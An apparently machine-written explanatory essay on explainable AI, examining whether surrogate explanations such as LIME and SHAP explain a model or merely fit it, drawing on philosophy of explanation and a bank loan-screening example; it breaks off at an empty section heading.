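# What an Explanation of an AI System Should Provide Beyond a Hypothesis That Fits

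## What is being explained, and what a best-fitting hypothesis is

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops methods for helping people understand what AI systems do and why. Current XAI responds to a problem with machine learning, in which engineers let a program derive its own rules from data and often end up with a system too complicated for anyone to read. Many XAI methods search for something simple, such as a short rule or a weighted list of factors, that matches the system's behaviour as closely as possible, and present it as the explanation. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether a hypothesis explains the facts just because it fits them, and the same question applies to these methods.

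Philosophers divide an explanation into the *explanandum*, the thing that needs explaining, and the *explanans*, what someone offers to explain it. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) uses the stock example of a broken window. The explanandum is that the window shattered, and the explanans is that someone threw a rock at it. The explanandum is clear in this example, but with AI systems, confusion often starts with what needs explaining.

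Suppose a bank uses a neural network to screen loan applications. For each applicant, the network receives the debt ratio (debt as a share of available credit), the number of late payments, the average age of the applicant's accounts and the number of accounts in good standing. It estimates the probability that the applicant will fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone above a cutoff. One applicant is refused and asks why. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists these inputs among the features in the credit models of FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO, however, uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and cites interpretability as a reason for the choice.

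A neural network is a long calculation built from many small steps of the same kind. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁ … xₙ by *weights*, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function φ. The result, a = φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), is the unit's *activation*. Activations feed into the next layer of units, until the last layer produces the estimate. The activations change with every application, but the weights stay the same. Nobody picks the weights by hand. Training, as Räz describes it, adjusts them to reduce the error on a set of past cases (here, old loans and whether the borrowers repaid), and a separate test set shows whether the network predicts well on cases outside its training. Anyone with access to the file can read off every weight and activation, but Schuster and Boge (2025) write that neither laypeople nor researchers know which features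 of the data a deep network (one with many layers) focuses on, or how it gets its answers right.

### Three things a person may want explained

The applicant is asking about a single refusal, so an answer has to cite something about this application and this network, for example that the accounts are only eleven months old on average and that the network counts young accounts against applicants. The bank's compliance officer has a different explanandum, the model's general behaviour, and wants to know how the network treats late payments or young accounts across all applicants. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) gives the usual labels: a *local* method explains one prediction and a *global* method explains the whole model. An economist who borrows the model for research may not care about the bank's software and may want to explain the facts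 about borrowers that the network picked up, namely whether people with young accounts really do default more often, and why.

A correct answer to one of these questions can mislead someone who was asking another. Late payments might be the main influence on the network's behaviour overall but have nothing to do with this refusal, because this applicant never missed one. The difference between explaining the model and explaining the borrowers is even larger. Zachary Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending. It may then be true of the network that a higher limit would have got the applicant the loan, even though it would not have changed the applicant's ability to repay.

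He also retells a medical case in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern was in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" was an accurate description of the model. But anyone who took it as a description of the disease, and gave asthma patients lower priority for care, would have removed the treatment that produced the pattern.

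Räz's notation separates these questions. It distinguishes the system in the world S, the dataset D drawn from it, the function F from inputs to predictions, the model M that computes F, and the optimisation procedure O that trained M. The applicant wants one output of F explained, the compliance officer wants F explained, and the economist wants S explained. Räz then asks which of these parts belong in the explanans, and uses the answer to dispute the common claim that people on the receiving end of algorithmic decisions have no interest in a model's inner workings. They may well not want M itself explained, but M may still belong in the explanation of their output. An account that draws on the model and its training may give them insights that nobody could get by trying inputs and observing the outputs.

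Two widely read papers use the field's main words for different items on this list. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "explanation" for a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of the behaviour of a black box, a model that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. Rudin states explicitly that the word refers to how the model works, not how the world works. In her example, borrowers who have fallen behind on their existing debts are, according to the black box, at higher risk of defaulting on another loan. Without the words "according to the black box", the sentence is a claim about borrowers, so a reader can easily mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world.

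Zachary Lipton uses the word "interpretation", and he uses it more broadly. He argues that an interpretation can be informative without shedding light on a model's inner workings. A diagnostic model might help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, and the bank's loan officer might likewise check how loans turned out for five earlier borrowers who resembled the applicant. Sometimes the real goal is to explore the data, and the prediction task is just a means to that. Lipton differs from Rudin only partly, though, since half of his classification concerns transparency, which is about how a model works. The two also use similar words for different things, which can confuse newcomers. Rudin's "interpretable" model is close to Lipton's transparent one, while her "explanation" belongs with his *post hoc* interpretations, which people extract from a model after training.

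Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, treat Rudin and Lipton as representatives of a narrow and a broad view of XAI, respectively, and give an example that only the broad view covers. Particle physicists wanted to know whether a network trained to separate signal from background had picked up certain physical quantities by itself. Adding those quantities to the training data hardly improved its performance, but statistically removing the information about them from the data ruined it. So the network had been extracting that information, and the physicists had found out what it learned without learning how it stored or used the information.

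### Abduction, or inference to the best explanation

The idea that we can have reason to believe a hypothesis because it explains something is much older than machine learning. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term *abduction* for reasoning of this form: someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Suppose the refused applicant has a spotless payment record, which makes the refusal surprising. If the network penalised young accounts heavily, the refusal would be a matter of course, so the applicant has reason to suspect that the network does this.

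Peirce's conclusion is deliberately weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, he placed abduction at the stage of inquiry where people come up with hypotheses, and left it to later testing to decide whether they were any good. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the schema cannot describe how anyone arrives at a new idea, because A already appears in the second premise. He considered reading the schema as a filter that picks out hypotheses worth testing, but rejected that too, since infinitely many hypotheses may account for a given fact. Peirce never mentions a *best* explanation in his writings on abduction.

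Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper gave "inference to the best explanation" its name. On his account, we infer that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would, but we must first be able to reject the alternatives. Before concluding that the network penalises young accounts, the applicant must therefore be able to reject other explanations, such as that a clerk mistyped the debt ratio or that the network reacts to some combination of inputs nobody has thought of. Harman mentioned simplicity, plausibility, explaining more and being less ad hoc as things that make one hypothesis better than another, but he declined to go further. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, condenses the resulting procedure into four steps: observe something, generate hypotheses about it, judge how plausible they are, and select the best one as the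 explanation.

The philosopher Peter Lipton (a different person from Zachary Lipton) did the most to clarify what "best" could mean. *Inference to the Best Explanation* (Peter Lipton, 2000) distinguishes the *likeliest* explanation, which is most probably correct, from the *loveliest*, which would provide the most understanding if it were correct. The likeliest explanation may not be the loveliest. For example, saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly true but provides almost no understanding. Similarly, the bank could say that the network turned the applicant down because it rates applicants of this kind as high risk. No one could dispute this explanation, but it wouldn't tell the applicant anything new.

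Lipton thinks the theory has to be about loveliness, because telling scientists to infer the likeliest hypothesis doesn't tell them how to identify it. He claims that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, judging a hypothesis more probable because it would cover more phenomena, predict them more precisely, specify a mechanism, unify things that looked unrelated or simplify the overall picture.

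His main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who investigated childbed fever in a nineteenth-century Vienna hospital. Nearly all the cases occurred in one of two maternity wards. Epidemic influences in the surrounding districts could not explain a difference between two wards of the same hospital, but infection by medical students could, since they came straight from autopsies and examined women only in the first ward. When Semmelweis had them disinfect their hands, the difference disappeared. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same case. He argues that Semmelweis looked for the one circumstance that differed between the wards and removed it, which is John Stuart Mill's method of difference and does not rely on any notion of explanatory loveliness. Norton found that in one scientific example after another, the favoured hypothesis won because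 the evidence contradicted its rivals or because the rivals needed extra, unsupported assumptions.

Whoever is right about Semmelweis, any rule that tells people to pick the best candidate has a further problem. Such a rule is reliable only if the truly best explanation is usually among the candidates people thought of, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains. Otherwise they end up believing what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". Peter Lipton's version also requires the winner to be sufficiently good, which is a partial safeguard, but he admits that it's unclear how good that is. The applicant who has ruled out a typing error and settled on young accounts faces the same risk, since both hypotheses may be wrong about what happened inside the network.

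### Two meanings of "best fit"

When someone calls an explanation of an AI system the best-fitting hypothesis, they may mean that it makes a claim about the network that would account for what people observed, and that it did better than its rivals. Some AI researchers talk this way. Schirris (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, defines an explanation as a guess, conjecture or scientific theory about how something works, and wants good explanations to be open to criticism and hard to vary.

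More often in machine learning, the phrase describes a *surrogate*, a simpler model fitted to the complex one. The bank's data scientist decides in advance what counts as a simple model, such as a rule with two conditions, then runs ten thousand applications through the network and uses a program to find the rule whose answers differ least from the network's. That rule is the best hypothesis. Suppose it is "refuse if the debt ratio exceeds 45% or there are more than two late payments", and it agrees with the network on 90% of applications. The search compared only rules of the same shape and did not test any claim about what goes on inside the network.

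Rudin has two complaints about such a result. First, a surrogate that is right 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of the applicants, and the refused applicant, with no late payments, may be one of them. Second, and more importantly, a surrogate can match a black box almost perfectly while using completely different features. In Harman's terms, the 90% agreement is itself an observation that needs explaining. The network may compute something like the rule, or it may rely on the age of accounts, which correlates with debt and late payments among this bank's customers. The error score is the same either way, so choosing between these hypotheses requires an abductive step that was not part of the fitting procedure.

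(Confusingly, a branch of the field that works with formal logic also uses the term "abductive explanation". As Mattioli and colleagues define it, this is a minimal set of conditions on the input that suffices for the model's answer. It is neither a contest between hypotheses nor a fitted surrogate.)

The surrogate meaning of "explanation" became dominant for understandable reasons. Early expert systems such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on antimicrobial drugs, used explicit rules, so a doctor could ask for the reasoning behind the advice and get it. Most machine learning models have no such rules, and Mattioli and colleagues describe how explaining them came to mean finding a more readable stand-in. Machine learning researchers also already know how to fit one function to another. The fitting requires only the network's outputs, and it produces a score for comparing methods.

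Rudin also gives other reasons why people keep black boxes and explain them afterwards. Companies earn money from secret models, and many researchers believe that accurate models have to be opaque. She disputes this for data like the bank's, where each input has a plain meaning. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she worked with differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from being able to interpret the results and fix the data. A bank whose inputs have plain meanings could skip the surrogate and use a model that people can read.

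Fit matters when a surrogate is used, because a rule that mispredicted the model's decisions for most applicants would be useless as an account of how the bank's model treats them. But a better fit does not always explain more. Rudin observes that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model. A copy of the network agrees with the network on every application, but giving that copy to a refused applicant would explain nothing.

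Some philosophers would dispute even this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the modern debate begins with the deductive-nomological model, on which explaining an event means deducing it from premises that include a law. Erasmus and colleagues proposed in 2021 that one could explain a network's output in this way by listing the weights at every node and showing how they produced the result. Boge and Mosig call the proposal very sketchy and out of line with actual XAI methods. Such a list would at least describe the network itself, which the two-condition rule may not do, though the applicant could read the rule. Neither has been shown to give the reason for the refusal, and the fidelity score cannot supply it. An explanation therefore needs something in addition to fit.

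## How explanations are computed as fitted surrogates

The data scientist's two-condition rule had to match the network on all applications. The best-known XAI methods instead fit a new simple model for each decision, and that model only has to match the network on inputs similar to the one in question. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that made this approach popular. LIME is "model-agnostic" because it only runs the model being explained and never uses its weights, so it works on a vendor's secret formula as well as on a neural network.

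### LIME step by step

LIME first translates the input into a list of items that a person can recognise, each of them present (1) or absent (0). In a text the items are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels. For a loan application, the software sorts each number into ranges, so "accounts between six and twelve months old" becomes one item. The program then does the following:

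1. It creates several thousand variants of the input by switching off random selections of items, which means deleting words, greying out patches or moving a number out of its range.
2. It runs every variant through the network and records the output.
3. It gives each variant a weight that shrinks with distance from the original input.
4. It fits a linear model with only a few terms to the recorded outputs, so that errors on nearby variants cost more than errors on distant ones.

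The person sees the coefficients of that linear model, usually as a bar chart. The refused applicant might learn that the age of the accounts added 0.21 to the estimated risk and the clean payment record subtracted 0.11.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one formula:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the application and f is the network, so f(x) is the estimated probability of default. G is the class of simple models allowed as explanations, and g is one of them. The function πₓ measures how close a variant is to x. L is the error g makes in imitating f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The explanation, ξ(x), is the "argmin", meaning the g for which the sum of L and Ω(g) is smallest.

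The error term is a weighted sum of squares, L = Σ πₓ(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is a variant written as ones and zeros and z is the same variant converted back into a form the network accepts. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is a width set by the user. A variant at distance σ gets about 37% of the weight of an exact copy, and one at distance 2σ gets less than 2%. The penalty Ω is zero if g uses at most K items and infinite otherwise. Minimising L + Ω directly would take too long, so the program picks K items with the lasso (a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero) and then fits their coefficients by ordinary least squares. With 5,000 variants, explaining one prediction of a large random forest took under three seconds on a laptop.

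LIME can expose real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. The words with the largest coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This fault was obvious from the handful of terms in LIME's fitted linear model, but not from the accuracy score.

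"Why Should I Trust You?" also acknowledges two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of present and absent patches can't express the reason. If the model's output curves sharply even close to x, no linear model will imitate it well. LIME can report its error on the variants of x it generates, so a user can tell when the fit is bad.

In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) split surrogate methods into three replaceable parts: how to represent the input, how to sample around it and which simple model to fit. They also worked out that, for a table of numbers, a LIME coefficient compares having a value inside its current range with having it anywhere outside. The applicant's 0.21 therefore compares accounts aged six to twelve months with all younger and older accounts together, so the chart doesn't show whether an older account would help.

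The representation also introduces randomness. To run a variant with "account age out of range", the software has to draw an actual age at random, so two runs on the same application can produce different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had already reported that fitting LIME involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook, and Sokol and colleagues traced part of the randomness to this step. Fixing the random seed makes the explanation repeatable but doesn't improve it.

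### SHAP and the choice of weights

A year after LIME, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defined an explanation model as "any interpretable approximation of the original model" and introduced SHAP, which has since become the most common alternative to LIME. Like LIME, SHAP produces a sum with one term for each item, g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M, where M is the number of items. The terms come from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

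Take just two inputs, the debt ratio and the age of accounts, and suppose the network's average estimate over all applicants is a 20% risk of default. If only the applicant's debt ratio is known, the expected estimate is 25%. If only the account age is known, it is 30%, and with both it is 50%. How much of the extra 30 points belongs to the age of the accounts? Added first, age contributes 10 points (from 20 to 30), and added second it contributes 25 (from 25 to 50). The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, 17.5 points. The debt ratio gets the remaining 12.5. With more inputs the formula averages over every order in the same way:

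φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over all sets of inputs that leave out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive explanation with three properties. The terms must add up to the model's actual output, an absent item must get zero, and if the model changes so that an item contributes more (or just as much) whatever the other items are, its share must not fall. They also proved that weighted regression recovers the same values. Someone can run LIME's procedure, drop the complexity penalty and replace the distance weights by

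π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|)·|z′|·(M − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of items left on and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many out of M. The best-fitting line then has the Shapley values as its coefficients. This version is called Kernel SHAP.

Kernel SHAP's weights depend little on how close a variant is to the original. If an application has four items, a variant that keeps only one of them gets the same weight, 0.25, as a variant that keeps three, while a variant that keeps two gets 0.125. Because LIME and Kernel SHAP weigh errors differently, they can fit the same kind of line to the same network, both with the least possible error, and still report different coefficients.

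### Eight methods, one recipe

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that this relationship extends well beyond LIME and SHAP. Several popular methods don't appear to fit anything. They compute the *gradient*, which is the rate at which the output changes when someone nudges each input, and present it as the importance of that input. Han and colleagues proved that these methods also solve a fitting problem:

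g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, δ) ]

Here x₀ is the input to be explained, δ is a random disturbance of it, E is the average over disturbances, and ℓ measures error. All eight methods use a linear g and differ only in how they disturb the input and in whether g has to match the network's outputs or its gradients.

| Method | How it disturbs the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
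| LIME | switches items off, with weights that fall with distance | outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | switches items off, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | picks out one item at a time | outputs |
| C-LIME | adds random noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds random noise | gradients |
| Vanilla Gradients | adds noise of vanishing size | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | scales the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | gradients |
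| Gradient × Input | scales the whole input by a factor close to 1 | gradients |

Han and colleagues checked the proofs on models trained on two datasets, one of life expectancy in different countries and one of 9,871 home-equity credit applications. For 100 test cases, they computed each explanation twice, with the standard software and with their own fitting recipe, and the two versions were nearly the same. They left out C-LIME because it is an instance of the recipe by definition. The framework does not cover some well-known methods, such as Grad-CAM.

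They also proposed a sanity check. If the model is linear, a linear surrogate can copy it exactly, so a good method should return the model's own weights. SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did. LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input instead returned each weight multiplied by the applicant's value for that input. The weight for late payments is how much the estimate changes with each additional one. The product is also valid, but it measures how much this applicant's late payments contributed to the estimate, which is zero if there were none.

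Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns models that no member of G can copy. Let d be the smallest worst-case error, over all possible inputs, that any simple model in G achieves. The theorem states that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least d. This is because the explanation belongs to G, so its error must be at least d somewhere, and a neighbourhood can be drawn around that spot. When the model is as simple as its surrogates, d is zero, and the theorem guarantees only that the error is at least zero.

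A case small enough to do by hand shows what this means for "importance". Let the model be f(x) = x³ with a single input, and suppose someone wants to know how important x is at x = 0. Sample x evenly between −a and a, and fit the best least-squares line. By symmetry the line passes through zero, and its slope is the average of x·x³ divided by the average of x²:

slope = (a⁴/5) / (a²/3) = 3a²/5

The optimal fit depends on the range, giving x an importance of 0.6 when a = 1 and 2.4 when a = 2. As a shrinks towards zero, so does the slope, and Vanilla Gradients would assign x no importance here.

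The line accounts for exactly 84% of the variation in x³ whatever the value of a, so the user has to choose the range on grounds other than the quality of the fit. The choice matters because the line fitted with a = 1 is never off by more than 0.4 inside its range, but at x = 2 it gives 1.2 when the true value is 8.

Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile. They also found that when researchers test explanation methods against each other, the ranking depends partly on how the tester disturbs the inputs. When they set supposedly unimportant inputs to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and the other methods that switch off or scale the input did best. When they added small amounts of noise to those inputs instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best.

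### The most general definition

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, extends the same idea to almost every kind of explanation. Anyone who wants to explain a system has to make three choices:

- μ, a probability distribution over the queries that the explanation should answer
- E, the class of explanations that are allowed
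- D, a measure of the error between the system's true answer and the explanation's answer

Write C for the system together with the inputs of interest, q(C) for the true answer to a query q, and Sₑ(q) for the answer that an explanation e gives. The best explanation is the member of E with the lowest expected error, or *risk*:

L_μ(e) = average over q drawn from μ of D( q(C), Sₑ(q) )

In LIME, the queries have the form "what is the output for this variant?" and are drawn mostly from near x, E is the set of linear models with at most K terms, and D is the squared error. In the cubic example, μ is uniform over the range, E is the set of straight lines, and D is again the squared error. The definition also covers explanations of internal computation, because a query can be about what would happen if someone forced a unit inside the network to a certain value.

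The definition requires people to state choices they usually leave implicit. The refused applicant needs a μ concentrated on variations of one application, while the compliance officer needs a μ spread over everyone who applies to the bank. The best two-condition rule for one of them may be a poor one for the other, even though neither has made a mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that finding the explanation is an objective problem once μ, E and D are fixed. If the lowest risk that any member of E achieves, called the *residual risk*, is high, then no allowed explanation is good, even the best one.

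Still, the definition lets a researcher choose μ or E so that a favourite explanation has the lowest risk. The paper acknowledges this and requires only that researchers report their choices. Several explanations may also tie for the lowest risk, in which case the evidence does not single one out. The framework measures fidelity to the system rather than what people understand, and the paper says it isn't meant for usability studies. An explanation could have zero risk and be unreadable, unless whoever defined E excluded unreadable ones.

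### Does a surrogate explain, or only rationalize?

All of these methods produce a second model, separate from the one making the decisions, so Rudin suggests calling their outputs "summary statistics" or "trends" rather than explanations. Her main example of a surrogate that uses different features from the original model is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to COMPAS with race as an input, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

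How far this example counts against surrogates in general depends on where the inputs used to fit them come from. In records of real defendants, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can attribute to race an effect of the other two. LIME generates its own inputs, which protects against the particular error Rudin describes. If a model received a person's race but ignored it, changing only race would not change the output, and the fitted coefficient would be close to zero.

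SHAP can easily lose this protection, though, because its basic definition uses the expected output *given* the known inputs, which brings the correlations back in. Suppose the bank's network receives the number of late payments but gives it no weight, and suppose that among the bank's customers late payments rise and fall exactly with the debt ratio. Learning either number then changes the expected estimate by the same amount, so the Shapley formula splits the credit equally between them, even though the network ignores late payments. Kernel SHAP as usually run treats the inputs as independent and would give late payments no credit. Both calculations satisfy the theorem that makes Shapley values unique, because the theorem does not specify how to compute v(S).

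Philosophers have turned Rudin's suspicion into a more general argument. Babic and colleagues (*Science*, 2021) called the understanding people get from post hoc explanations "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls the argument the *rationalization objection* and states what he takes to be its best version. In this version, a surrogate computes a different function from the original model and matches it imperfectly. Anything with both defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding, so surrogates do not.

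Fleisher accepts both defects but denies that they prevent understanding, because celebrated scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature and amount. It treats the molecules as if they never attracted one another, which is false, and its predictions fail outside certain conditions. Students who learn it still understand gases better than before. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours using a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods *idealizations*.

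He names three ways idealizations aid understanding and argues that LIME's explanations do the same. They simplify, as a linear equation does. They flag what makes no difference by setting it to zero, as the gas law does with the forces between molecules and LIME does with greyed-out parts of an image. And they focus attention on one pattern among many. He suggests that it is more useful for an applicant to know that a small change in income would affect the decision than to know what an enormous change in existing loans would do. LIME focuses on the small changes because it considers only nearby inputs.

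Fleisher's reply answers the objection as he states it. If a model couldn't provide understanding because it was different from its target and imperfect, much of physics couldn't either. But he has shown only that a surrogate can be an idealization, and he admits that a false model can also be simple. Whether a particular LIME output is an idealization depends on conditions that the gas law meets and LIME often doesn't.

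Flagging is the clearest case. By Fleisher's own account, it works because a competent user sees at once that the zero is false and understands what the modeller meant by it. A physicist knows that molecules interact and that this hardly matters at ordinary pressures. But an applicant who finds no bar for account age on a LIME chart cannot tell whether age made no difference or came sixth when K was five. Physicists also know when the gas law breaks down, whereas in the cubic example the only sign of where the line stops working is the value of a, which a bar chart doesn't usually show.

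Fleisher himself raises the concern that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features mattered most, and that some methods are easy to fool. He answers that surrogates should meet the standards scientists apply to any model, such as predictive power, and that successful uses "may (or may not) be relatively rare at the moment". His disagreement with Rudin is narrower than it looks, because he argues that the research programme isn't misguided in principle, while her advice concerns what a court or a bank should rely on today.

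Two other defences use the comparison with science. Mittelstadt and colleagues had argued that XAI should not concentrate on surrogates, because these resemble scientific models more than everyday explanations. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) accepts the resemblance but argues that it is an advantage, since scientific models adapted to their users offer an indirect path to objective understanding. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that Rudin's readable models are themselves simplifications of the world, so anyone who accepts an imperfect model of borrowers should also accept an imperfect model of a network, provided people know where it differs from the network.

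That second argument only works for someone who wants to explain the borrowers. If the bank decides with a short readable rule, the rule may predict repayment only crudely, but it describes exactly how the bank decided. A surrogate adds a second gap, between the explanation and the model that refused the loan, and this is the gap that matters to the applicant.

### Saving the observed behaviour

A different defence holds that a surrogate doesn't have to resemble the network's inner workings. It draws on constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's philosophy of science, which says a scientific theory has to be *empirically adequate*, meaning that it gets the observable facts right. Scientists who accept a theory commit to working with it, but they don't have to believe what it claims about things nobody can observe. If two theories are both adequate, scientists may choose one simply because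 it is more useful.

In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues apply this to black boxes by translating empirical adequacy into three tests. A theory must agree with every output observed so far, predict new outputs well enough for its user, and be revisable by an algorithm when it fails. Their program, CoBoT, builds a theory out of boxes. One box might assign the label "refuse" to every application with a debt ratio between 30% and 45% and accounts between six and fourteen months old. If the network approves an application inside that box, CoBoT breaks the box into single observations and merges them again into boxes that fit all the data. The finished theory can answer many questions, whereas LIME fits a new surrogate for each one.

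This position is attractive to someone outside the bank. An auditor who can only submit applications and read the replies has no other facts to explain, and a theory that has survived thousands of attempts to refute it deserves some trust. The position also avoids overclaiming, since the auditor never asserts that the network contains boxes.

Müller and colleagues want their boxes to reflect the reasons behind the outputs, so they do not rely on observed behaviour alone. They concede that even a decision tree in perfect agreement with the network would give no grounds for believing that it reflected those reasons, because functionally different models can fit equally well. They therefore let a local explanation method select which inputs each box may use. If that method is LIME, the boxes depend on its choice of neighbourhood and its random numbers. The test on new cases is also less independent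 than it sounds, because CoBoT decides which boxes to consult by first running the local method on the new application, and in the published algorithm that method takes the network's own output as an input.

A deeper difficulty is that the position counts the network's reasoning as unobservable. Van Fraassen had in mind things like electrons, which nobody can see. The bank can record and change every activation in its network, so for the bank these are observable facts, and a theory that accounts only for inputs and outputs leaves most of them out. On a strict reading of constructive empiricism, then, the company that owns the model still has to explain its internals, even if an outside auditor does not.

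### Statistics of a function

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, want to drop the comparison with theories. Like Rudin, they regard the outputs of LIME and SHAP as statistics. A statistic compresses something large into a few numbers, as the median does with a country's incomes, and LIME and SHAP compress a function of many inputs into one number per input. Their outputs are therefore the same kind of object as an error rate or a fairness measure, and whether any of these explains something is a separate question.

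According to Bordt and colleagues, a statistic informs people only if it has an *interpretation*, which means that it formalizes an intuitive concept and the link between the two is clear. They describe two ways to establish this link. People may formalize a concept in several independent ways and find that the results are all equivalent, as happened with the concept of a computable function. Or they may list the properties that any formalization must have and prove that only one formula has them all.

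Their main example of an explanation that passes is the *counterfactual explanation*, the input closest to the original for which the model gives a different result. For the refused applicant, it might be the same application with accounts averaging fourteen months old instead of eleven. It clearly shows what would have to change to get a different prediction, and it is equally clear that this applies only to this application.

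In their view, feature importance fails because LIME, SHAP and related methods are all supposed to show which inputs were important for a prediction, but they give very different answers, so they can't all be formalizing the same concept. The results of Han and colleagues support this, and the cubic example illustrates it, since 0, 0.6 and 2.4 are all possible values for the importance of one input at one point.

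Lundberg and Lee listed three properties and proved that one formula satisfies them. Defenders of SHAP can reply that this is exactly what Bordt and colleagues ask for, but it is not enough, because the proof leaves open how to treat unknown inputs. In the late-payments example, that decision determines whether an ignored input gets half the credit or none. "Importance" therefore covers at least two concepts here, what the network uses and what its output correlates with.

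These methods do answer questions. The slope of 0.6 is a good answer to "what straight line best describes the output between −1 and 1?", and Sokol and colleagues stated the question behind a LIME coefficient in one sentence. But the chart reaches readers without that sentence, under a heading such as "importance", so they decide for themselves what question it answers.

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% read the output as evidence about the world, for example about which smartphone features customers prefer. They then tested the explanations on simulated data with known relationships. The explanations often looked reasonable on average but were sometimes far off, even for models that predicted accurately. Among the properties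 of the data, correlation between inputs contributed most to these errors. As *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues, even a faithful explanation of a reliable model doesn't show that the model reaches its outcomes in the way the phenomenon does. Wang and colleagues recommend using such explanations to propose hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods.

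Counterfactuals also involve arbitrary choices. Finding the "closest" one requires a distance, so somebody has to decide whether three months of account age is a smaller change than two points of debt ratio, and a different decision may produce a different counterfactual. But whatever distance was used, anybody with access to the network can check whether it would approve the altered application by submitting it. A reader can't do a comparable check on the statement that account age has an importance of 0.21 without also knowing the neighbourhood, the weights and the number of terms allowed. The program also searches for counterfactuals in the network itself, so Rudin's objection that surrogates are imperfect copies does not apply to them.

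The nearest application that a network would approve doesn't show how the network reached its refusal, because two networks can refuse the same applicant through quite different calculations and still have the same nearest approved application. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the statistical view for questions about which outputs accompany which inputs, but points out that many claims about neural networks concern other things, such as whether a certain component carries out a certain step. Testing such a claim requires changing the component and observing what happens.

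## Explanations that must predict the effect of interventions

A sharp fall in a barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. Falling air pressure causes both, and pushing the needle down by hand wouldn't change the weather. The deductive-nomological model has trouble ruling out the barometer reading as an explanation, because the storm can be deduced from the reading and a law linking barometers to storms. Philosophers who tie explanation to causes rule it out by also requiring an explanation to correctly predict the effects of *interventions*, which are deliberate changes to one part of a system, made to see what follows.

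The bank's surrogate may also match the network's decisions without capturing what causes them. If the network uses only the age of accounts, the two-condition rule can still match it on most applications, because this bank's customers with young accounts also tend to have late payments. But if someone changes the number of late payments from three to zero on a refused application with a low debt ratio, the rule switches to approval while the network still refuses.

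### What would have happened otherwise

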